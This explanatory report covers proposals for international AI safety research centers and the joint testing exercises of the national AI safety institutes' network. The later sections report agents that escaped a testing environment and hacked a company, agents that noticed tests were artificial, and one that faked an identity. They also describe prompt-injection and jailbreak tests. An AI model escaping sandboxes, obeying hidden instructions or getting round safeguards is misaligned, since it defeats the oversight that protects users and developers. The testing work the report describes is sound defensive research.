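# International AI safety research centers as an alternative to joint AI development

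## What is an international AI safety research center?

An international AI safety research center is a body through which several countries conduct or fund research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, while each country and company continues to build AI systems separately. The center does not build the most advanced systems itself, unlike a joint development project, in which several states would build them together.

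### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called model weights. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, has it guess the next word or piece of a word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right guess more likely. For example, it makes "Sea" a little more likely after "The Rhine flows into the North". Trillions of these corrections produce a network that writes fluently and has learned a good deal of fact and reasoning, but does not yet behave like an assistant.

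In the second stage, developers show the model sample answers, reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, and set it mathematics or programming tasks whose results a program can check. According to *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, progress by early 2025 depended heavily on this second stage and on methods that improve a model's answers when it is used.

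All this takes compute, meaning specialized chips and time on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that training a highly capable model requires thousands of AI chips working together. Few organizations can pay for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it, so many developers guard theirs closely. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download.

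### What safety researchers do

Engineers don't program a model's behavior line by line, so much of safety research consists of finding out what a model does and why.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. For example, if a developer rewards a model for answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. A researcher can measure this by asking each of a set of factual questions twice, once plainly and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes. It is harder to change the training so that the model does this less but still accepts correction when the user is right.

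Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. If a model answers "Tokyo" when asked for the capital of the country where Mount Fuji is, it may have first identified the country as Japan, or it may only have a stored link between the mountain and the city. A researcher can record the numbers inside the network, look for a pattern associated with Japan in other contexts, and replace it with the pattern for Italy. If the answer changes to "Rome," that is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

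An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a program with a known security hole and count how many times it breaks in over a hundred attempts.

The break-in test needs only black-box access, which means using a model through its inputs and outputs. The Mount Fuji experiment needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal states.

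AI safety research covers more than these examples. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides it into creating trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. A central laboratory would probably be weakest at monitoring and intervening, because some risks appear only when a particular application is in use, as Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out.

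### From a shared agenda to joint development

Countries can cooperate on safety in several ways, and the forms differ mainly in what members hand over.

| Form | What members pool | What stays national or private |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research agenda | A list of priorities | Money, staff, compute, models |
| Joint grant fund | Money, and the choice of projects | Researchers' employers, most compute, models |
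| Network of national institutes | Test methods, some results, joint exercises | Budgets, staff, legal powers, agreements with developers |
| Common institute | A budget, a staff, a research program | Large compute, models |
| Laboratory with its own compute | All that a common institute pools, plus chips and engineers | The building and sale of frontier models |
| Joint development | Chips, researchers, model weights, decisions on what to train | Whatever members choose to build outside the project |

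The lightest form is a shared research agenda, which commits no funding, and one already exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting of scientists from different parts of the world and names the areas that need more investment.

National institutes also exist, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Chatham House reported that the UK, the US, Japan and Canada had such institutes, and that these had begun to sign bilateral agreements. It found no single coordinated global institution for research on safer AI.

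A common institute would put researchers from several countries under one director, as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) did for scientists from East and West during the Cold War. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious laboratory, called an AI Safety Project, with substantial compute, engineers, and access to models through agreements with leading developers. It would publish its safety findings. As an incentive to join, member states could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or receive affordable licenses to them.

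"Safety research center" covers the grant fund, the common institute and the laboratory. It excludes an agenda, which has no organization of its own, and a network is a borderline case because the research stays under national control. Joint development falls outside the term, though the boundary could shift. Ho and colleagues assign it to a separate institution, but they expect that institution to do safety research too and think it could become a leading safety laboratory.

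The heavier forms are also harder to undo. Although a country can stop paying into a fund next year, it cannot take back model weights that a partner has copied.

### The economic case

Safety knowledge is largely a public good. When one developer uses a published safety test, others can still use it, and it is hard to stop them from doing so. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the research.

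Suppose five countries consider five safety projects. Each project costs €10 million, and everyone can use the results. The figures below are in millions of euros.

| Project | Value to each country | Value to all five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A country deciding alone will pay for project A at most, because B would cost it 10 and give it a benefit of only 8. Once one country has paid for A, the others have no reason to pay for it again, so the five end up with a single project. As a group, however, they would gain from funding A, B, C and D, and only E would cost more than its total benefit. If they split the 40 cost of those four projects evenly, each country pays 8 and receives 30, a net gain of 22. Without an agreement, the country that pays for A gains 4 and the other four gain 14 each.

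Every country does better under the agreement, but it is fragile because a country that stays out while the other four fund the same projects receives 30 and pays nothing, which is more than the 22 it would get by joining. Inducements to join, such as the cheap licenses, therefore matter.

Companies face a similar problem. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms may therefore invest too little in preventing them, while those that invest heavily risk falling behind faster rivals. Firms will still pay for safety research that produces a capability spillover, a by-product gain in what AI systems can do. Training on human ratings, for example, grew partly out of safety research and also made commercial assistants far more useful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that underinvestment is likely in exploratory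 research, where the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others.

A center could also replace work that would have happened anyway. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the possibility that collaborative research would weaken leading developers' incentive to do their own. In the example, one country might have paid for project A anyway, in which case the agreement would add three projects rather than four.

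The public-good argument supports funding safety research jointly, which can be done without an international center. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* favors public grants and suggests that compulsory insurance could push AI firms into a joint venture on safety research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers choose and fund projects, with a government adding matching funds. Either scheme could operate within one country, but it would then not account for the benefits to other countries. It would also not give rivals a clearer view of who is working on what, a diplomatic benefit that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes to joint research.

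The case for a laboratory also depends on the equipment being too expensive for members to sensibly buy alone. This was true of the accelerators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments set up in 1954. It is less clearly true of AI safety research. Compute is expensive, but the scarcest resource may be frontier models, which belong to a handful of developers.

### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

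Discussions of this topic often use the phrase "CERN for AI", which has referred to two different things. Chatham House uses it for a body that would coordinate AI safety research and would probably not control the most capable systems. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies and eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) similarly describes one facility that would centralize the training of frontier models.

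Some uses mix the two. The Centre for Future Generations wants a European institution that would study interpretability and reliability and also scale promising approaches into cutting-edge systems. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, once spoke of a "CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that advocates seldom say which version they mean. According to a reply that its author drafted with an AI model, the Simon Institute, a policy organization, has catalogued 14 proposals and 3 existing projects under the label.

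The confusion matters because people apply arguments for or against one version to the other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists a frontier version and a safety version among the possibilities, warns that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions ever of the power of international organizations. This is a serious objection to a body that controls the world's most advanced AI, but a weak one to a body that studies other people's models. Similarly, Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of all others could take its time over safety when it needed to. A safety research center would not provide this benefit, because its members would still be competing with each other.

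### Access, resources and use

Whether a center is worth having depends on three things, and the public-good argument settles none of them.

One issue is access to models. Ho and colleagues think researchers can work on evaluations through a model's ordinary interface, and that interpretability research needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models. If they are right, a center could do a good deal of research with open-weight and older models. Chatham House, however, says research on frontier models would require privileged access to the models and their training data. Pre-release access lets researchers examine a model before its developer makes it public. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, may see still more. Developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse all these kinds of access.

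The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its proposed institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That includes building advanced systems, so a center that only studies models should need less, though how much less depends on the research. In early 2025 the European Union capped compute investment in any one of its "AI factories" at €400 million. The think tank estimated that this would buy about 5,000 leading chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. Staff may be harder to get than chips. Ho and colleagues worry that a center would draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they can observe new systems as they are built.

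Finally, the center's value depends on developers using its results. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* assumes that the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will. If so, a center that cannot compel developers to act would change little. This may be too pessimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though it finds limited evidence on how well those measures work over the long term. Even if a published method is free to download, applying it may delay a launch by weeks. If developers decline to wait, the projects will be worth much less to the five countries in the example than the table assumes.

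## Who has proposed one since 2023, and what would it do?

Proposals for an international AI safety research center range from a laboratory with its own chips to a group of funds that would pay researchers where they already work. They also differ on whether such a body should help regulate AI and how soon it should admit rival states.

### An earlier plan for general AI research

In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States and its allies set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute. In May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University developed this recommendation into a blueprint in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*.

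The institute would run a laboratory at a US university, offer fellowships and residencies, and hold conferences. Its main sponsor would be the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research. The foundation would fund it through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant under which the agency stays involved in the work. Allied governments would share the cost and negotiate a founding agreement on governance, research security and the research agenda.

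The institute would do basic and applied AI research as well as work on governance. Zhang and colleagues wanted it to support democratic values, economic growth and US leadership; safety was not its main purpose. They invited only "like-minded" countries, which almost certainly excluded China.

Part of their case applies to any international center. They cite a Georgetown University analysis of publications from 2010 to 2019, which found that papers with authors in four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited, followed by papers from three countries and then two. This is weak evidence that a new institute would improve research, because strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and a paper with authors in four countries already has readers in all four.

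### The AI Safety Project

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would concentrate on technical safety research, on the scale of CERN or of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. It is one of four bodies they outline. The others are a commission to build expert agreement about AI's risks and opportunities, a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them.

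The Project's work would include measuring how reliable and how dangerous models are, finding training methods that reduce risky behavior, and designing safeguards for models in use. If a developer found that its model sometimes helps users break into computer networks, the Project could build a test that measures how often this happens, retrain copies of the model in several ways to see which lowers the rate most, and work out how an operator should monitor the model afterward. The retraining takes engineers, chips and model weights, and few university groups have all three.

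Ho and colleagues expect a large project to achieve more than scattered groups because its stature and resources would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety, and because those researchers would share results quickly. They do not estimate how many it would attract. If most came from developers' own safety teams, the Project would partly relocate existing research.

According to Chatham House, another possible advantage is that a center trusted by several developers could compare their models side by side. A single developer usually can't examine its rivals' models in depth. The center could also produce shared tools, such as robustness tests and datasets for detecting harmful bias.

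Because countries perceive AI risk differently, Ho and colleagues expect the US and UK governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the Project. Membership should broaden later so that developers and governments elsewhere recognize and use its findings. The Project need not be an intergovernmental organization like CERN or ITER.

Without a treaty, the founders could probably start sooner and give companies a formal role, but they would give up some protection. Chatham House points out that CERN is better shielded from political pressure than a national laboratory could be, because its convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organization and provides for direct contributions from governments. A Project that depended on voluntary gifts from AI companies would find it much harder to publish unwelcome findings about their products.

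The Project would need someone to decide which results are safety findings to publish and which are other valuable inventions to share only among members. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety finding, but it also makes the model a better product. Publishing it would take away a commercial advantage that members may have been promised, while keeping it for members would leave developers elsewhere using less safe methods.

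Ho and colleagues describe several ways a developer could lose control of a model it shares. A participant could copy the weights, or train a second model on the first one's answers until it behaves similarly. Someone who learns how the model was designed and trained could also try to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest protections such as limiting membership, dividing information among staff, controlling how researchers use a model, and reviewing work internally.

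Limiting membership conflicts with the aim of broadening it. The Project could let a small group work with the most sensitive models and publish the results for everyone else, but outsiders would then have to trust experiments they could not repeat. Close allies might accept this. It would be a serious weakness if the findings were meant to persuade a rival government that a model is dangerous.

Ho and colleagues are cautious about what the research would achieve. They rate several international functions against four goals. For ensuring safe development and use, they give safety research a "maybe" and setting standards a "yes." They give safety research a "no" for spreading the benefits of AI, harmonizing regulation and managing geopolitical risks. They also leave open whether the Project is the most effective way to advance safety research, because it might not get adequate access to models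 and might take experts away from where developers build them.

Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an independent contractor for OpenAI. These five were well placed to know what would worry developers. Both companies also had a stake in the design, because it relies on agreements with developers and would not compel them to hand over models.

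### Research in the service of a regulator

Also in 2023, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organization in London, proposed a laboratory with more leverage, provisionally named Sentinel. The UK would found it as a national laboratory without waiting for other countries to agree, and would invite them to join. Within five years, it would become the "brain" of an international AI regulator.

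The argument for combining the roles is that nobody yet has a settled theory of how advanced models behave, and researchers keep discovering new abilities in models already in use. A rule based on earlier tests may therefore miss what current models can do. If the same organization does the research and advises on the rules, it can change both as it learns.

Sentinel would examine the most capable current models and develop ways to control them. Companies could at first pledge to give Sentinel their code and other details, and a law could later require them to. Member governments could also refuse to buy any model above a certain capability threshold until its developer had run Sentinel's evaluations. How much pressure this puts on a company depends on how much of its revenue comes from governments.

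The proposal uses DeepMind's budget as a reference point, roughly £1 billion a year before its 2023 merger with another Google AI team, and argues that a laboratory too small to matter globally is not worth funding. This is reasonable for an organization that has to keep up with frontier developers, but less convincing for research that needs little compute, where a modest grant can still pay for a useful test.

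Sentinel would try to understand frontier AI without advancing it. But it would also try to invent new kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and could match existing systems if built at a larger scale. If it succeeded, it would have a competitive AI system and be close to joint development. A center that wants to stay out of the AI race would have to decide in advance what to do with such a system.

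A regulatory role would also give companies less reason to show a center's researchers weaknesses in their models in the hope of getting help, because the researchers' colleagues could block a launch. But a center without that power depends on companies' goodwill. Chatham House favors keeping regulation elsewhere, with a CERN-like body complementing national laws and other international organizations. It warns that technical fixes to models could distract from regulation and public accountability.

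### Assessing research instead of doing it

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) wants research to come before regulation. He describes a cycle in which researchers identify risks, lawmakers respond, and governments pay for studies of whatever remains unclear. His main example is car safety. In the United States, specialists use accident data to design crash tests, regulators use the results to update their standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. For decades before this cycle began, people discovered the dangers of cars largely through accidents.

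Frazier thinks research on AI risk needs stable funding, expertise and independence, and that national bodies will struggle to provide all three. He points to the proposed US National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and others access to data and compute. Its planners wanted $2.6 billion to serve about 19,000 users. They also wanted it to encourage innovation and preserve American dominance in AI, so a researcher there might find it hard to justify a long risk study that had no commercial value.

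Frazier also cites the Superconducting Super Collider, a US particle accelerator projected to cost $5 billion. The House of Representatives voted to halt its funding in 1992, while CERN was working on a similar machine at a much lower cost. He concludes that even a rich country may not sustain large scientific projects alone. But international organizations also depend on national budgets. Frazier reports that the United States withdrew about $2 million from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2017, nearly half of the panel's annual operating expenses.

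Frazier wants governments to pool their resources but doubts that a CERN for AI would work. CERN's founders were a small group of European countries with similar aims, and several later closed national laboratories and moved the resources to CERN. Particle physics had little direct military or commercial use, whereas governments now see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Even close allies limit what they share. For example, US law bars Japanese nationals from some sensitive research that the US government sponsors.

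He considers a body like the IPCC more feasible. The IPCC has experts review existing climate research, and its 195 member governments oversee the process. Each IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and an AI version would have to report much more often. It would probably also have to pay its experts, since people with AI skills have many lucrative alternatives to months of unpaid work.

A panel that reviews other people's studies fits only part of Frazier's argument. He begins with the shortage of chips, data and researchers, which is a reason to build a shared laboratory. A review panel needs far fewer chips, but it can't fill gaps in the studies it reviews. If no one has tested whether a safeguard works on frontier models, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing. It is therefore better understood as a companion to a safety research center than as a type of one.

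The United Nations already has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A new center would have less reason to write its own general assessments and could concentrate on the experiments they lack.

Frazier's paper appeared in a series funded by the Knight Foundation and Meta. According to the series, neither funder chose the topics or authors or had an editorial role. Meta still has a stake in whether governments regulate AI before they research it.

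### Who would set the agenda?

Both Frazier and Chatham House look to CERN for ways to keep a center independent. Each CERN member state sends two delegates to a governing council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists. Each state has one vote regardless of how much it contributes, which depends partly on the size of its economy.

Frazier likes this arrangement because countries with little money or AI expertise may still suffer heavily from AI's risks. Equal votes would let them push for research on, say, how models behave in languages that commercial developers neglect. But an AI center would depend on a few members for things other than money. A country whose companies supply most of the frontier models could threaten to withhold them after losing a vote. Equal votes would then give smaller members less influence than they do at CERN, where members share equipment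 they built together.

Companies could gain influence in a similar way. Chatham House worries that large technology firms could capture a center because they have more resources and expertise than the public sector. Frazier recommends that the founding document ban commercial research, which would remove one route to influence. A company could still offer more access to researchers who study questions that suit it.

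### Funds for research across a political divide

A grant fund avoids some of these problems because it can support researchers in rival countries without bringing them into one laboratory. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, moved toward this idea. In October 2023, IDAIS (2023) asked developers and governments to spend more on AI safety and governance research. In September 2024, participants at a meeting in Venice proposed a way to organize the spending.

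*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a 2024 account of the Venice meeting, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield among the participants. Bengio and Hadfield had also worked on the AI Safety Project proposal. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds," with money from states, philanthropists and companies. It also calls for states to treat safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

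Besides basic safety research, the funds would support methods for verifying what a developer or state claims about an AI system. For example, a developer could test a model and record a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later use a trusted device to confirm that the model in use has the same fingerprint, without seeing the weights. This would show that the model in use is the one the developer tested, but not that the tests were good. Rivals have a reason to develop such methods together, because neither will rely on a device it suspects the other has rigged.

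The published texts differ on how large the funds should be. The target is "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development in the version in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, and a third in the text that Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Other wording differs too, including the definition of the evidence that developers should provide for a model's safety, so these are probably different drafts.

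A third of the world's spending on AI research and development would be a very large sum, about €33 billion for every €100 billion spent in a year. The Centre for Future Generations proposes spending roughly that much over three years on a European institution that would also build advanced systems. "A significant fraction" could mean much less, and governments could start far lower, as those behind the Alignment Project have done.

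Funds can start quickly because grant holders already have employers and offices. They can also support competing approaches to the same problem. But a grant does not give a researcher access to a frontier model, and several independent funds could pay for overlapping work while neglecting more expensive research. A proposed US–China institute modeled on IIASA would instead bring researchers from the two rival states together.

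The designs compare as follows.

| Proposal | Main work | Members and legal form | Funding | Compute and model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral AI Research Institute (Zhang and colleagues) | General AI research and governance | The US and like-minded countries; cooperative agreement with a US agency | National Science Foundation and allied governments | Laboratory at a US university |
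| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Technical safety research | Governments, companies and civil society, with broader membership later; treaty optional | Collective contributions; no budget | Large compute; models by agreement with developers |
| Sentinel (Tony Blair Institute) | Safety research and testing for a regulator | UK national laboratory, open to other countries | UK government at first; DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a reference point | Enough compute to work near the frontier; models by pledge or law |
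| Risk research body (Frazier) | Regular expert assessments | A broad group of governments; panel similar to the IPCC | Pooled, continuing contributions | Some technical infrastructure; mostly existing research |
| CERN for AI safety (Chatham House) | Safety research and shared testing tools | Member states; CERN's convention as a possible template | Public funding | Own computing facilities; privileged access to models and training data |
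| Safety and verification funds (IDAIS) | Grants for safety and verification research | Several funds with public and private donors | "A significant fraction" or a third of AI research and development | Whatever grant holders can obtain |

These bodies would differ enormously in cost. The IPCC appears to run on a little over $4 million a year, based on the share the United States withdrew, while Sentinel's reference point is about £1 billion. A cost estimate for "an international center" means little until its supporters specify whether it would review studies, award grants or run frontier models on its own chips.

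### The appeals of autumn 2026

Political leaders have recently put more emphasis on control than on joint research. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). On September 21, 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It acknowledges that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, then discusses the risks of rapid development and recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards.

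The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluations by people with sufficient access. According to Asianet Newsable, it also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

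The Call's supporters on September 22 included leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed, and that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

Recent incidents may explain the emphasis on control. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures. Research might eventually prevent such failures, but mandatory testing and incident reports could affect the next model a company releases. The article adds that the Call does not outright suggest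 slowing AI development.

A research center could still help carry out these demands. If governments are to meet when a model becomes able to attack computer networks without human help, someone has to design a test of that ability and decide which score should trigger the meeting. Verification also needs methods that rival governments trust. The Call's closest demand to pooled research is that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. A center could provide this for countries that can't afford a capable institute of their own, even if the United States and China stayed out. But the developers of most frontier models are based in those two countries, so the center would then have to negotiate access to the models from outside.

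## What do national AI safety institutes already do together?

Governments already cooperate on AI safety through a network of national institutes that compare how they test models. The network is the closest thing yet to an international center, so its record gives some idea of what a center would add.

### The network and its change of purpose

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members agreed to work with safety researchers, develop good testing practice, find common ways to interpret results, and share tools with countries that have less expertise. The US institute became the network's chair.

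At the launch, members and several nonprofits pledged a total of more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fake sexual images and impersonation fraud. The pledges were separate, and the network itself did not get a budget.

In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST also said CAISI's work in the international network is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence."

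The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. That focus is narrower than the 2024 mission and resembles CAISI's new mandate, which may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

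All ten founders were still members when the network met in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, which has its own safety body, is not a member.

### Three joint tests

The members' main joint work has been three testing exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
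| Date | October–November 2024 | First presented February 2025 | First presented July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak tests, one of them open-weight |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak tests |
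| Subject | Arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Refusal of harmful requests | Fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity |

#### The same model with different scores

The first exercise tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on public tests that were already too easy for the best models. Their ease did not matter much, because the aim was to learn how to test together. On one test of grade-school math problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

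According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, staff compared their code and the model's answers and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on answer length. For example, a program written to match "18" may reject "18 dollars," and a short limit may cut the model off before it finishes a correct calculation. After the institutes fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

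Singapore's first result implied that the model got about 10% of the problems wrong, compared with less than 4% in the US result. Suppose a similar gap appeared in a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, and governments had agreed to require extra safeguards at a score of 90%. The model would need the safeguards in one country but not in the other. If each country had tested a different model, a comparison between the two models would be just as unreliable. Institutes therefore have good reason to agree on methods before they use each other's results.

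A second test, on reading comprehension, included questions that the text did not answer. The UK measured the model's score at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the others had used basic ones. Neither approach was a mistake, because basic instructions better show what an ordinary user will get, and carefully improved ones better show what a determined attacker could get. The institutes therefore have to agree on what they want to find out, as well as on the code.

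The institutes found the faults in the math test because their scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have gotten the same wrong score and might have missed the faults. Shared definitions and scoring rules, with some independent runs, would probably work better than one program for everyone.

#### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili, and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all the languages. A third model graded the answers, and staff from the participating institutes checked the grades in languages they knew.

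In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning but then gave some of the harmful instructions, so someone who looked only for a warning would miss the harmful content.

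Vij and colleagues also found that a translated prompt may need different names and cultural references to make sense. A national institute's own staff can often make these changes, whereas a center would have to recruit people for each language. The scores are only indicative, because they come from one run per language and most languages had few people to check the grades.

#### Agents with tools

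In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email and file search to carry out tasks. The part on fraud and data leaks had 156 tasks in each language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that carried a risk, such as posting several tweets when one included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

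The larger model handled an average of 46% of the tasks safely, and the smaller one 23%. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Some agents also detected that the setting was artificial. One created a fake identity for a social security application while advising responsible use of such "simulations."

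Two other models graded the agents' behavior. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on automatic grading would therefore often overestimate how safe an agent was.

The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

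The members are learning from one exercise to the next. In the third, for example, Singapore kept the automatic grades separate from the human graders' sheets because participants had asked for this after the second. The number of named contributors also grew from 46 to 70. But the exercises were mainly about methods, and the published results of the second and third do not show which model got which score. A government that wants to know whether a new frontier model is dangerous still has to test it or get results from someone who has.

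### Written guidance in 2026

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide before a test what they want to learn from it and report enough detail for others to repeat it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five open questions, such as how much to publish about a test when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

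The UK then sought cooperation beyond the network's usual work. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the UK would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Other governments had become interested after UK AISI's tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Germany belongs to the network only through the European Union, so direct cooperation with it would be new.

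Kendall also promised guidance on evaluation in July. The network completed its first best-practice document around the time of its Seoul meeting. The document advises outside evaluators on how to choose a test, record the settings and scoring rules, find out the most a model can do, and keep logs for tracing errors. The three institutes ran into much the same problems in 2024. Turning that experience into common advice took about 20 months, during which developers released several generations of models. The network plans to work on agents next.

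### The UK–Canada partnership

Members also make agreements in pairs. On October 13, 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to exchange information regularly on frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods. They agree only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would take the two countries closer to a common institute.

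The full statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Four of these countries belong to the network, but the network's other six members, including France, Japan and Kenya, cannot use that channel. Governments may therefore share their most important findings with intelligence allies and use the network only to share methods. A center with broad membership would have the same problem.

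On November 12, the UK and Norway agreed to explore similar cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers shared testing practice, along with computing infrastructure and defense. Norway is not a member of the network, so these agreements extend cooperation to more countries, but each commits only the two governments that made it.

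### The Paris text of November 2026

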